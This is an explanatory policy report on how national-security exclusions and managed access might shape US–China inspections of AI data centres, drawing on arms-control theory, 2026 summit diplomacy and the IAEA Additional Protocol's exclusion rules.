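# National-security exemptions and managed access in AI inspections: what the United States and China might require, and when equal rules become discriminatory

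## Why AI inspections run into state and commercial secrets

An AI inspection is a visit by foreign or international officials to a site of large-scale AI work, usually a data centre, to check that the host state is keeping an agreement. No treaty provides for such visits yet. Researchers took the idea from arms control, where inspectors have counted missiles and measured uranium for decades, and have drafted several agreements that would depend on AI inspections. The consent of the United States and China matters most because they are the main frontier states, meaning states whose companies or agencies can train the most capable AI models. Both keep military, intelligence and commercial secrets in the buildings that inspectors would need to enter.

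### What an inspector would have to find out

Most of the drafts regulate computing power. Developers train a model by running an enormous amount of arithmetic over data until the model's internal numbers, called weights, produce useful output. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which need power and cooling that outsiders can notice. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this visibility as a reason to begin with computing, because data and algorithms are harder to watch.

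The size of a training run is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers it performs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban new runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ban would have an immediate effect, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 already took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The draft agreement also requires any group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a monitored facility. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one NVIDIA H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision, and sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025. A group of connected chips large enough to fall under such rules is called a covered cluster.

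In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers a milder bargain, in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and let each other monitor them, with no cap on the size of the runs. The aim is to give each side warning. Both versions are uniform regimes, in which a state's inspection duties depend on what it does and not on which state it is.

A count of chips is not enough for an inspection. Sixteen H100s working at half their peak speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while ten thousand would need a little over two days. The count is therefore nearly enough to tell whether the owner of a small cluster could have broken the ban, but for a large cluster the inspector has to know what the chips were doing.

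Monitoring from outside is not enough. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, or some 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. That threshold is about six hundred times the size at which Scher and colleagues want monitoring to start. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven call for on-site inspectors and six include challenge inspections, which a state can request when it suspects a breach, possibly at an undeclared site.

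Once inside, the inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They would also check the cabling. Chips that train one model together must exchange large volumes of intermediate results, whereas a finished model answering questions (inference) sends out little more than text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore suggests grouping chips, for example 128 at a time, with fast links inside the group and a slow one to the outside. Such a group could serve users but could not efficiently join a larger training run.

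The hardest thing to establish is what the chips run. Scher and Thiergart propose that the operator register its jobs and that inspectors verify enough of them to leave too few unexplained chip-hours for a forbidden run. One way to verify a job is recomputation, which means rerunning part of it to check that it was what the operator said. Some rules would require inspectors to have more access. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses reviewing training runs for novel methods, and running text detectors over the training data if an agreement limits the use of AI-written text. These checks would show inspectors some of the most valuable material the company owns.

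### What the same visit gives away

The most obvious secret an inspection could expose is the model's weights, because anyone who copies them has the model without paying to train it. The training methods are a close second, including the mixture of data, the order of the training stages, and the techniques that keep ten thousand chips busy. A cluster that rents out capacity also holds data from customers who never signed an agreement with a foreign government.

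States also have secrets to protect. A register of jobs may show which facilities do military or intelligence work, and an adversary can use that for targeting or sabotage. Daley adds that chip inventories and utilisation records reveal how fast a state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks are. An analyst might even work out the timing of a laboratory's experiments from a series of bare compliance reports, particularly by combining them with hiring records and satellite images. The inspected state must also consider that better tools may one day be used to reanalyse the stored data. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which concerns private auditors, raises a similar fear of leaks, theft and sabotage (*Frontier AI Auditing*, 2026). Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their own plan.

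### The trade-off between transparency and security

Negotiators faced this problem long before AI. In early 1963, as Daley recounts, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered to allow three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States asked for seven. Inspections were useful because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, but they could also be used for spying. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

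Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, put the problem into a bargaining model. State B could arm in secret. State A could answer with force or with arms of its own. Both save money if A rewards B for holding back, but B will hold back only if cheating costs it at least as much as it brings in:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret attempt to arm succeeds within one period, and τ is the chance that monitoring catches an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the surplus the deal creates, which A can withdraw as punishment. G is what B gains by being armed instead of punished, k is the cost of the attempt, and δ discounts the future. Better monitoring raises τ, which raises the left side. A therefore cannot rely on B unless monitoring reaches a minimum level, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

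A second condition, the security requirement, puts a ceiling on τ. What A learns on its visits may also improve its prospects in a war or an arms race, and past some point A does better by breaking the deal and using what it knows. A deal with inspections can exist only if the minimum lies at or below the ceiling. In the model, if inspections leak nothing useful, some deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, because B can allow enough inspection to make cheating hopeless without losing anything.

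Coe and Vaynman support this with cases. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and at the office that both hid weapons work and protected Saddam Hussein. The United States was then backing attempts to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Washington took the obstruction as a sign of guilt. Captured recordings make this the best documented of their cases, but it is extreme, since few inspecting states are trying to bring down the government they inspect. Britain between the world wars is a closer parallel to a frontier state today. It accepted treaty limits on battleships, which spies could count in the shipyard, but resisted inspection of its land and air forces because visitors would have seen how low its stocks had fallen.

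The trade-off may be steeper for AI than the model's usual examples suggest. Seeing inside a missile base helps a rival attack it, while seeing weights or training methods helps a rival build the AI systems both sides are racing to develop. Commercial secrets in this field are therefore also strategic secrets.

### Where AI computing stands among other technologies

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares twenty-four weapon technologies on two variables. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Inspectors have to see more when it is low. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration means that whatever inspectors see reveals more about other military and civilian activities.

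| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from the 1970s: limits became possible, at first without inspections | Warships, aircraft, armoured vehicles: states relied on their own intelligence or restricted when and where inspectors could go |
| **Military use hard to tell apart** | Nuclear material: states accepted intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since the 1970s: almost no agreements |

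Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the dead zone. Nuclear material falls outside it because the nuclear industry is a niche, so an inspector who knows everything about a country's reactors knows little about its tanks or aircraft factories.

They put AI in the dead zone. In a chapter for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), they argue that checking AI models would probably require disclosing the models' algorithms, training data and intended uses. For that reason, they reject the popular idea of an AI counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

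Their argument is strong against a ban on military AI, because someone would have to read the software to learn its purpose, but weaker against a limit on training. A uniform regime would restrict training runs by size, whether or not they are military, and big runs leave physical traces. Daley therefore places frontier computing somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology in ease of verification. Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, has published a similar view, that verification in AI is possible but not trivial.

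Military and civilian uses of AI computing are hard to inspect separately, because one cluster may serve scientists, paying customers and an intelligence agency in the same week. On a favourable reading, large-scale AI computing resembles warships and aircraft, on which states did reach agreements but tightly restricted inspectors.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that is right, the clusters worth monitoring will keep getting smaller and harder to tell from ordinary ones. An exemption for military work would create a different problem, because somebody would have to decide which work is military.

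### Whose inspectors

Nuclear history offers two models of inspection, safeguards and arms-control verification, and *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, with James McKeon, 2026) criticises writers on AI for conflating them. Under safeguards, the IAEA uses declarations, measurements and visits to check that a state does not divert nuclear material from its civilian programme to weapons. In arms-control verification, rival states check each other's compliance with limits they have accepted in a treaty, using methods that may be very intrusive or entirely remote.

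For a state with secrets, two-party and multilateral inspections differ largely in who does the inspecting. The IAEA sends international civil servants. Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which abolished a class of American and Soviet missiles, thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory for thirteen years to monitor the trucks leaving it, and Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties and found that two-party treaties used the parties' own inspectors in 95% of cases, while treaties with many members used inspectors from an institution in about 47%.

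For AI, Scher and colleagues assign verification to a technical body serving a wide coalition, but also support separate checking by the United States and China. Coe and Vaynman observe that a neutral inspectorate could in principle remove the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets by telling each side only whether the other complies. Both sides would have to believe that no rival had placed its own people in the inspectorate. The experience of UN inspectors in Iraq suggests that working for an international body does not guarantee that trust.

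### Three concessions at one data centre

Three kinds of concession might win the frontier states' consent. An exemption, or carve-out, is any rule that removes a site, an activity or a piece of information from inspection, or reduces how much it is inspected. Imagine a data centre with 20,000 H100-equivalents in three halls. A company trains its next model on 10,000 in the first hall and rents 5,000 in the second to customers. The 5,000 in the third hall run work for an intelligence agency.

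Under a national-security exclusion, the inspectors never enter the third hall. They count chips and check workloads in the other two, and rely on the government's word for the third. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran had a similar gap. Coe and Vaynman note that it provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but none of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives, and they defend the gap as a concession needed to get a deal at all. At the data centre, such a gap would be serious, because the 5,000 chips in the third hall, running at half speed, could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under five days.

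Managed access lets the inspectors into all three halls on agreed terms. Staff cover the screens and labels, and the inspectors follow a fixed route and open a random sample of racks to count chips and trace cables. They learn how many chips the agency has and whether fast links join the third hall to the first. They do not learn what the agency computes, so they cannot rule out a forbidden run inside the hall. The INF Treaty negotiations also ended in limited access. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but gave this up when they realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms.

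Checking without disclosure is meant to answer inspectors' questions about workloads while keeping the workloads secret. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose taps on every data cable that enters or leaves a cluster. The taps record a hash of the traffic, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the data. Nobody can feasibly reconstruct the data from the hash. An auditor can later pick a stretch of traffic and require the operator to send the original data to a closed facility, which checks compliance without exposing the contents. A device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only an agreed answer is called an information barrier. The INF negotiators had a simple one, a sensor at the factory gate that registered whether a missile was a banned type and revealed no technical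 details of the permitted ones. The AI version is still a design, and its inventors expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

All of these concessions could be open to every party in the same words, but some parties would benefit more than others. A state with no military AI clusters gains nothing from a national-security exclusion, and inspectors could see everything it has, while a frontier state could close to them the data-center halls where its most capable systems may be running. If the exclusion is also self-judging, meaning that the state claiming it alone decides what it covers, outsiders cannot dispute its scope. States without nuclear weapons have long made a similar complaint about nuclear inspections.

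## What the United States and China have said about inspection

By December 2026 neither the United States nor China had agreed to let foreign inspectors into its AI data centres. Neither had rejected a specific plan, and no public record shows that either was offered one. On AI, their leaders' three meetings that year produced a promise to talk and a channel for reporting incidents. The claim that exempting military computing would win both governments' consent is therefore a guess about their motives, based on what they have said about related matters. Those statements give the claim some support, but they point at least as strongly to other obstacles.

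### Three summits without inspection

Official talks on AI began in May 2024, when American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss military uses. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, but the agreement gave neither side a way to check on the other. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) recommends building on that agreement with an official dialogue on military AI.

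Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's account of the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), lists aircraft, beef, soybeans and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Two days after its release, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Liu, in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compares the two governments' accounts and finds that Washington emphasized deals while Beijing emphasized a doctrine. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* nevertheless ranks the AI talks among the summit's most important results, and warns that concerns about access, verification and security could hinder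 them.

The plans for the dialogue became more definite when Xi visited Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists, as the seventh of eight outcomes, a China-U.S. AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with a further exchange due in November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House used nearly the same words, quoted in Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), but wrote "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. It did not define an incident. Before the summit, American officials had proposed an alert system for incidents that count as threats to national security. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two sides also promised a memorandum on crisis communication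 between their armed forces.

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an AI system malfunctioned and the other side mistook the malfunction for an attack. But it relies on self-reporting. The state that had the incident decides whether to call and what to disclose, and the other state has no right to visit the site or see the logs.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The most specific commitment became public a day later, when Treasury Secretary Scott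 Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither government put the understanding into a written statement after the talks, and Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither has explained how it would work.

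None of these texts or reported understandings includes inspection. The November understanding would also be especially hard to inspect. An inspector can count chips and trace cables, but can't tell from the hardware whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it. Any records of the decision would be in some of the most secret systems a state owns, which a national-security exclusion would close to inspectors. The one restraint on military AI that the presidents reportedly reached in 2026 would therefore depend on trust under nearly any inspection agreement that the two armed forces could accept.

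### Washington on international control

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made the clearest American statement. He wrote after the September summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and that the United States rejects any attempt to build "a globalist scheme of control". According to Stan, Washington has also asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI.

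Kratsios objects to an international authority making the rules. His objection would rule out a worldwide inspectorate modeled on the IAEA, even one that exempted military sites. It applies less directly to a two-party treaty under which American and Chinese officials would visit each other's sites, as American and Soviet inspectors once did at each other's missile factories. Kratsios did not discuss that possibility. The administration could oppose world bodies and still accept reciprocal visits, although nothing it has said in public shows that it would.

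At home, the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports the vice president's defence of this position. Two documents came out on 29 September. The executive order made "super intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The provisions on review are in a separate voluntary accord, which Trump signed with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

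According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), each company promised to maintain "robust internal controls", work with an independent external auditor who assesses whether those controls function, and have a committee of its own board evaluate the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would oversee it. The accord's text says it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

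Some members of Congress want to place government evaluators inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act would do this, the publication Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). The bill is a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

### Why a government's own inspectors are different

A company that admits American evaluators takes a limited risk. The evaluators can go to prison under American law for leaking what they see, and their employer wants the company to stay ahead of its Chinese competitors. A Chinese inspector who memorised a training method there would take it home to a government that could use it. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, domestic review poses little problem for the security requirement, because the knowledge stays on the host's side.

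Evaluation by the U.S. government does little to reassure a rival, because if the government itself ordered a forbidden training run, its evaluators would be poorly placed to tell Beijing. The United Nations notes that the European Union, the United States and China all have audit or self-reporting arrangements, but that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

Domestic review could still help prepare for foreign inspections by training people to examine data centres and requiring companies to keep records that a foreign inspector might sample. The think tank IFP recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes build the technical capacity together.

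### Beijing on sovereignty and human control

China speaks more favorably of international governance. Its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative calls for respect for national sovereignty, equal rights to develop AI, and human control of the technology. Xi called for human control again at both autumn summits; The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) contrasts his September appeal with Trump's resistance to curbs. The phrase describes an aim but does not specify who would check that it is met.

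Sovereignty does not rule out inspections, because a state can consent to them. China and the United States both admit the IAEA to some civilian nuclear sites, under agreements that exclude military activities. But Beijing can readily cite sovereignty to refuse any visit it has not approved and to insist that both sides have the same obligations.

Chinese officials already have considerable access to information about AI services in China. Under the interim measures on generative AI that took effect in August 2023, providers of public-facing services that can influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. Regulators can require a company to explain the source, scale and type of its training data, and officials must keep confidential any state or commercial secrets they learn. Chinese officials can therefore obtain much of what a foreign inspector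 might want to know, but the companies' duty to disclose it extends only to them.

The measures do not cover systems that developers never offer to the public in China. An agreement limiting large training runs would have to cover those systems too, because a run uses the same amount of computing power whether or not the developer releases the model.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's chips

The best evidence of how Beijing might react to monitoring built into hardware comes from a trade dispute. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA to explain suspected "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip the company had designed for China to satisfy American export rules. The regulator pointed to calls by American lawmakers for location tracking in exported chips, and to claims that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technology was mature. NVIDIA denied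 that its chips contained backdoors.

Some verification plans require more intrusive measures than location tracking. The United Nations' list of possible mechanisms includes hardware that attests to what AI developers do. If Beijing distrusts chips that might report their location, it will probably also distrust chips that report what they compute, at least when an American company makes them.

The episode is weaker evidence about inspection in general, because nobody had offered China a reciprocal agreement and the tracking would have served American export controls. Beijing also had a commercial reason to discourage purchases, since it wants Chinese companies to use Chinese chips. It might respond differently to a device that engineers from both countries had designed and examined, or to the cable taps that Cankaya and colleagues propose, which do not depend on processors that both sides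 trust.

### What experts from both countries propose

Five days after the Shenzhen meeting, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how the two countries could turn goals for AI governance into concrete claims that someone can check. It discusses three complementary approaches, called oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, and considers how the two sides could develop the tools through research that both trust.

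The paper is expert opinion and commits neither government. It concludes that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding "practical, mutually acceptable arrangements" will take more research, testing and discussion with public authorities and industry. It is useful as evidence that researchers from both countries could agree on a common description of the problem.

Other Chinese specialists have expressed similar views. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* argues that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University, wants practical cooperation to continue alongside competition (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). But one expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic"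 and prefers narrow steps. Her examples, which do not include inspection, are technical exchanges, scenario exercises and incident channels.

### Whether secrecy is the real obstacle

An exemption can win a government's consent only if that government wants the agreement but fears inspection. In 2026 there was little sign that either the United States or China wanted a limit on AI development. Trump and Xi both rebuffed calls from the American technology sector to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators suspected Washington of seeking talks because it feared losing that lead.

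How much an exemption for secrets would matter depends on the agreement. A cap on training would stop the leader from extending its advantage and might stop the follower from catching up, so both could object even if inspectors learned no secrets. Daley considers a milder agreement, in which each side declares large training runs and lets the other monitor them, which leaves both free to race. Concern about secrets would be a larger part of any objection to that agreement, and an exemption would be more likely to change whether a country accepts it.

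Export controls complicate both versions. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese entities rent in overseas data centres, AsiaOne reports. An inventory for inspectors would show Washington which chips China had obtained and where it was short. China would still reveal much of this if military sites were excluded, because many of the chips are at commercial sites. Beijing might instead ask for relief from the controls, and Brookings lists how the controls relate to the dialogue among the questions the two sides need to settle.

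Each government also doubts the other. Aaj TV's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale theft of AI technology* (2026) reports an April 2026 memo in which Kratsios accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to distil American models, that is, to train new models on their answers. The memo is good evidence that secrecy matters to Washington, and an inspector might see far more than a customer does. It also shows why Washington would hesitate to take Chinese declarations on trust. An analyst quoted by ThePrint says that Chinese officials have questioned whether the United States sufficiently regulates its most advanced models.

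Exemptions make a state less afraid that inspections will expose its secrets, but they make the other side less sure that it is complying. Invented numbers can illustrate this using Coe and Vaynman's condition. Suppose a secret attempt succeeds half the time (λ = 0.5), the gain from success is 1.6 times the surplus from the deal (G = 1.6S), and the attempt costs nothing (k = 0). The deal then holds only if monitoring catches at least 60% of the attempts that have not yet succeeded. Suppose also that inspectors catch 80% of these in the open halls of a data centre, while outside intelligence catches 20% in an exempt hall that holds a quarter of the chips. The average across all the chips is 65%, which is above the threshold. But a cheating state would choose the exempt hall, where the rate is 20%, so the deal fails.

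Secrecy is therefore an obstacle, and it would probably prevent any agreement that sends foreign inspectors into military computing facilities. But it does not explain why the two governments have yet to seek a limit on commercial AI.

### What would show that an exemption mattered

The most convincing evidence would be a case in which a government refused a rule, received an exemption, and then accepted the same rule with little else changed. The 1963 test-ban treaty comes close. It left out underground tests, which War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* describes as the category that required intrusive verification. Leaving them out made agreement possible, but it removed them from the ban as well as from inspection, and the United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground.

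Successive drafts of an AI treaty would be more informative than speeches. A government that does not want a limit has a reason to cite national security, because that sounds better than wanting to stay ahead. Negotiators could test this claim by offering reciprocal visits to one commercial data centre in each country, with all classified work excluded. If a government still refused, military secrecy could not be its main reason, and the negotiators would have to consider commercial secrets, export controls or competition over AI. If it had rejected the same visits without the exclusion but accepted them with it, they could conclude that the exemption had changed its answer.

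## How nuclear safeguards exclude military activities

The Additional Protocol to the US safeguards agreement with the IAEA, in force since January 2009, lets the United States deny inspectors access to anything it considers directly significant to its national security, without giving a reason. It is the closest legal model for the exclusion that a state with frontier AI might want in an AI agreement. China's safeguards agreement and protocol give inspectors fewer rights. Both countries' arrangements have caused little trouble, largely because nobody inspects the United States or China to find out whether they make nuclear weapons.

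### Two classes of state

The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) defines nuclear-weapon states as those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The Department of Energy's *The Safeguards System of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2021) lists five: the United States, Russia (as heir to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. All other members are non-nuclear-weapon states, which renounce nuclear weapons and must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in all their peaceful activities. Kerr and Nikitin (2017) point out in *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* that the inspectors' mandate extends to military sites.

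Until the 1990s, inspectors could in practice visit only sites that a government had declared, and Iraq hid part of a weapons programme beside the facilities they were visiting. Joe Biden, then a senator, said in a 2004 debate that an enrichment plant might have stood across the hall from a declared facility and the IAEA would have had no mandate to enter it (*Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, Congressional Record).

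The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Model Additional Protocol, which a state adds to its existing agreement. The state then declares much more, including factories that make nuclear equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can also ask to see undeclared places, usually at 24 hours' notice. According to the IAEA, by June 2025, 191 states had safeguards agreements in force and 144 of them also had additional protocols.

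The nuclear-weapon states have none of these obligations. Each has instead signed a voluntary-offer agreement that opens some civilian sites to inspection. The United States promised this concession in 1967 in response to complaints about unequal treatment. Its agreement, in force since 1980, covers every nuclear facility in the country except those associated with activities of direct national security significance. The United States gives the IAEA a list of the covered facilities, and the IAEA chooses which to inspect. The United States can later remove a facility from the list.

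### What Articles 1.b and 1.c exclude

The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004) explains two rights that the United States added when it signed its Additional Protocol in 1998, having accepted the whole model text. Under Article 1.b, the protocol does not apply where it would give inspectors access to activities of "direct national security significance" or to related places and information. Article 1.c lets the United States use managed access to protect the same things.

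A site excluded under Article 1.b does not appear in the American declaration, and inspectors do not visit it. Under Article 1.c, the IAEA knows that the site exists and sends inspectors, but the hosts may cover equipment or shut down computers before the inspectors arrive. All states with an additional protocol may manage inspectors' access to protect commercial secrets, safety, or information that would help someone build a bomb. Only the nuclear-weapon states have claimed the right to manage access for national security in general.

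The working definition in the Department of Defense's *Application of the National Security Exclusion to the Agreements* (2019) is much broader than the word "direct" seems to suggest. It covers any current or former activity of the department associated with "military, national security, or homeland defense capability or intent". Examples include intelligence, weapons research, training, supply, infrastructure and staffing. The exclusion also covers places that the department owns, leases, funds or uses, or once did, and the information need not be classified.

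The department can also exclude a civilian site, such as a commercial laboratory, if a visit would bring inspectors too close to a neighbouring defence project. The exclusion does not cover American government property abroad, which the United States has to protect through agreements with the host country.

This is only the Pentagon's definition. The principles for using the exclusion are in a classified study that the Senate committee saw, so outsiders cannot tell how other agencies narrow or widen the term.

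### Who decides, and what the IAEA can do

The United States decides for itself when the exclusion applies. In April 2002 Kenneth Brill, the American ambassador to the IAEA, wrote to its director general that decisions to use the exclusion were "not subject to interpretation by, or justification to, any other party", and that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of its special rights. The IAEA did not reply. Senate staff asked officials in Washington and Vienna about the letter and found no sign of an objection. The Senate made its approval of the protocol conditional on the understanding that the United States would follow the letter.

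According to the Department of Defense, any lead US agency with national-security interests at stake has the right to invoke the exclusion. The lead agencies include the Departments of Energy, Defense, Commerce and State, the CIA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They settle disagreements under a 2008 presidential directive.

Linton Brooks, who then ran the agency in charge of American nuclear weapons, assured senators that the national-security exemption was "not a national inconvenience exemption". One Pentagon rule is hard to reconcile with that assurance, because it requires reviewers to exclude a facility until they have the essential information about it. The rule is a cautious way to protect secrets, but it may keep some sites closed because paperwork is missing.

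The IAEA has few ways to respond. It can ask the United States to clarify a declaration, and it can request a visit to an undeclared place. But Brill's letter limits questions about completeness to the civilian activities the United States has chosen to report, and the United States can refuse the visit under Article 1.b. Brooks told the committee that the IAEA has no right to challenge the refusal.

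A non-nuclear-weapon state that refuses access faces more pressure. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the IAEA's director general can call for a special inspection, which may need approval from its Board of Governors. The Board can also report a breach to the UN Security Council, as it did in 1993 after North Korea refused a special inspection.

### One workshop, from notice to declaration

A company might make parts for uranium centrifuges in one workshop and do research for the navy next door. The protocol requires the United States to declare centrifuge manufacturing, so the company has to report the first workshop to the Department of Commerce. Its defence contract also requires it to tell the Pentagon that it has to make this report.

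The notice goes to the Pentagon's programme manager for the navy contract. Under *National security exclusion*, a rule in the defence procurement regulations (DFARS), the manager can either assess whether and how inspectors could enter, or send the responsible treaty office a written justification for keeping them out.

The Department of Commerce sends the workshop's proposed declaration to the Pentagon, where an official called the nuclear treaty manager passes it to the armed services and defence agencies. They have 60 days to respond and must approve the declaration if it involves nothing of direct national security significance. If the navy reports that a visit would expose the research next door, the treaty manager verifies the exclusion and sends it to Commerce, which leaves the workshop out of the declaration.

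If the navy approves, the president must send the list of sites to Congress at least 60 days before it goes to the IAEA, and certify that every agency with a security interest has examined each site. Congress can block an addition by joint resolution if it sees a direct threat to national security, but it has no matching procedure for blocking a removal. The domestic checks therefore do more to stop the government from declaring too many sites than from declaring too few.

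Once the workshop is on the list, the IAEA can ask to visit at a day's notice. American officials negotiate the details with the inspectors and accompany them. If the Pentagon's members of the host team decide that managed access will not protect the navy's research, they withhold their agreement and refer the question to their superiors. If the superiors have not answered by the deadline, the Pentagon members must apply the exclusion.

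Even after a successful visit, the Pentagon can exclude the workshop from further inspections, for a set period or indefinitely, if circumstances change. A new contract or a new threat may count as such a change. The same applies to nuclear facilities already under safeguards.

### Inspectors, records and samples

Congress added further limits in the 2006 implementing law, codified in Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The law bars inspectors who are nationals of countries the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism. American officials must accompany all other inspectors at all times. The protocol separately gives the United States three months to reject any inspector the IAEA proposes.

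Inspectors may not see classified information. They may see pricing, personnel, patent or research data only if the protocol requires it. These limits hinder them little at a centrifuge workshop, since they can look at the machines. A similar clause in an AI law would hinder inspectors much more, because the log of a training run is research data and also some of the best evidence of what the chips did.

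The law is strictest about environmental sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces or collect material and a laboratory looks for traces of nuclear work. Sampling can reveal undeclared activities. Before allowing it anywhere in the United States, the president must report to Congress that it will not expose anything of direct national security significance. The president must also find that sampling is necessary to improve the IAEA's ability to detect secret work in a non-nuclear-weapon state. Congress specified that setting a good example to other countries does not meet this requirement.

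Even with these protections, the protocol took more than ten years to come into force. The Senate approved it in 2004, Congress passed the implementing law two years later, and the agencies then had to write regulations. A frontier state that won a similar exclusion in an AI agreement might still need years to prepare for its first inspection.

### China's agreement and the other three

China's safeguards agreement, which took effect in 1989, covers only the peaceful facilities that China designates, whereas the American agreement covers all facilities except those the United States removes. China therefore has little need for a national-security exclusion, because any site it does not designate is already outside the agreement.

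The two countries' additional protocols differ more. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Additional Protocol* (2024), China's protocol gives inspectors no physical access to any facility. China reports its nuclear trade and fuel-cycle work with non-nuclear-weapon states. The IAEA can compare these reports with those states' own declarations, which helps it find secret programmes elsewhere. The reports contain almost no information about nuclear work that China does alone.

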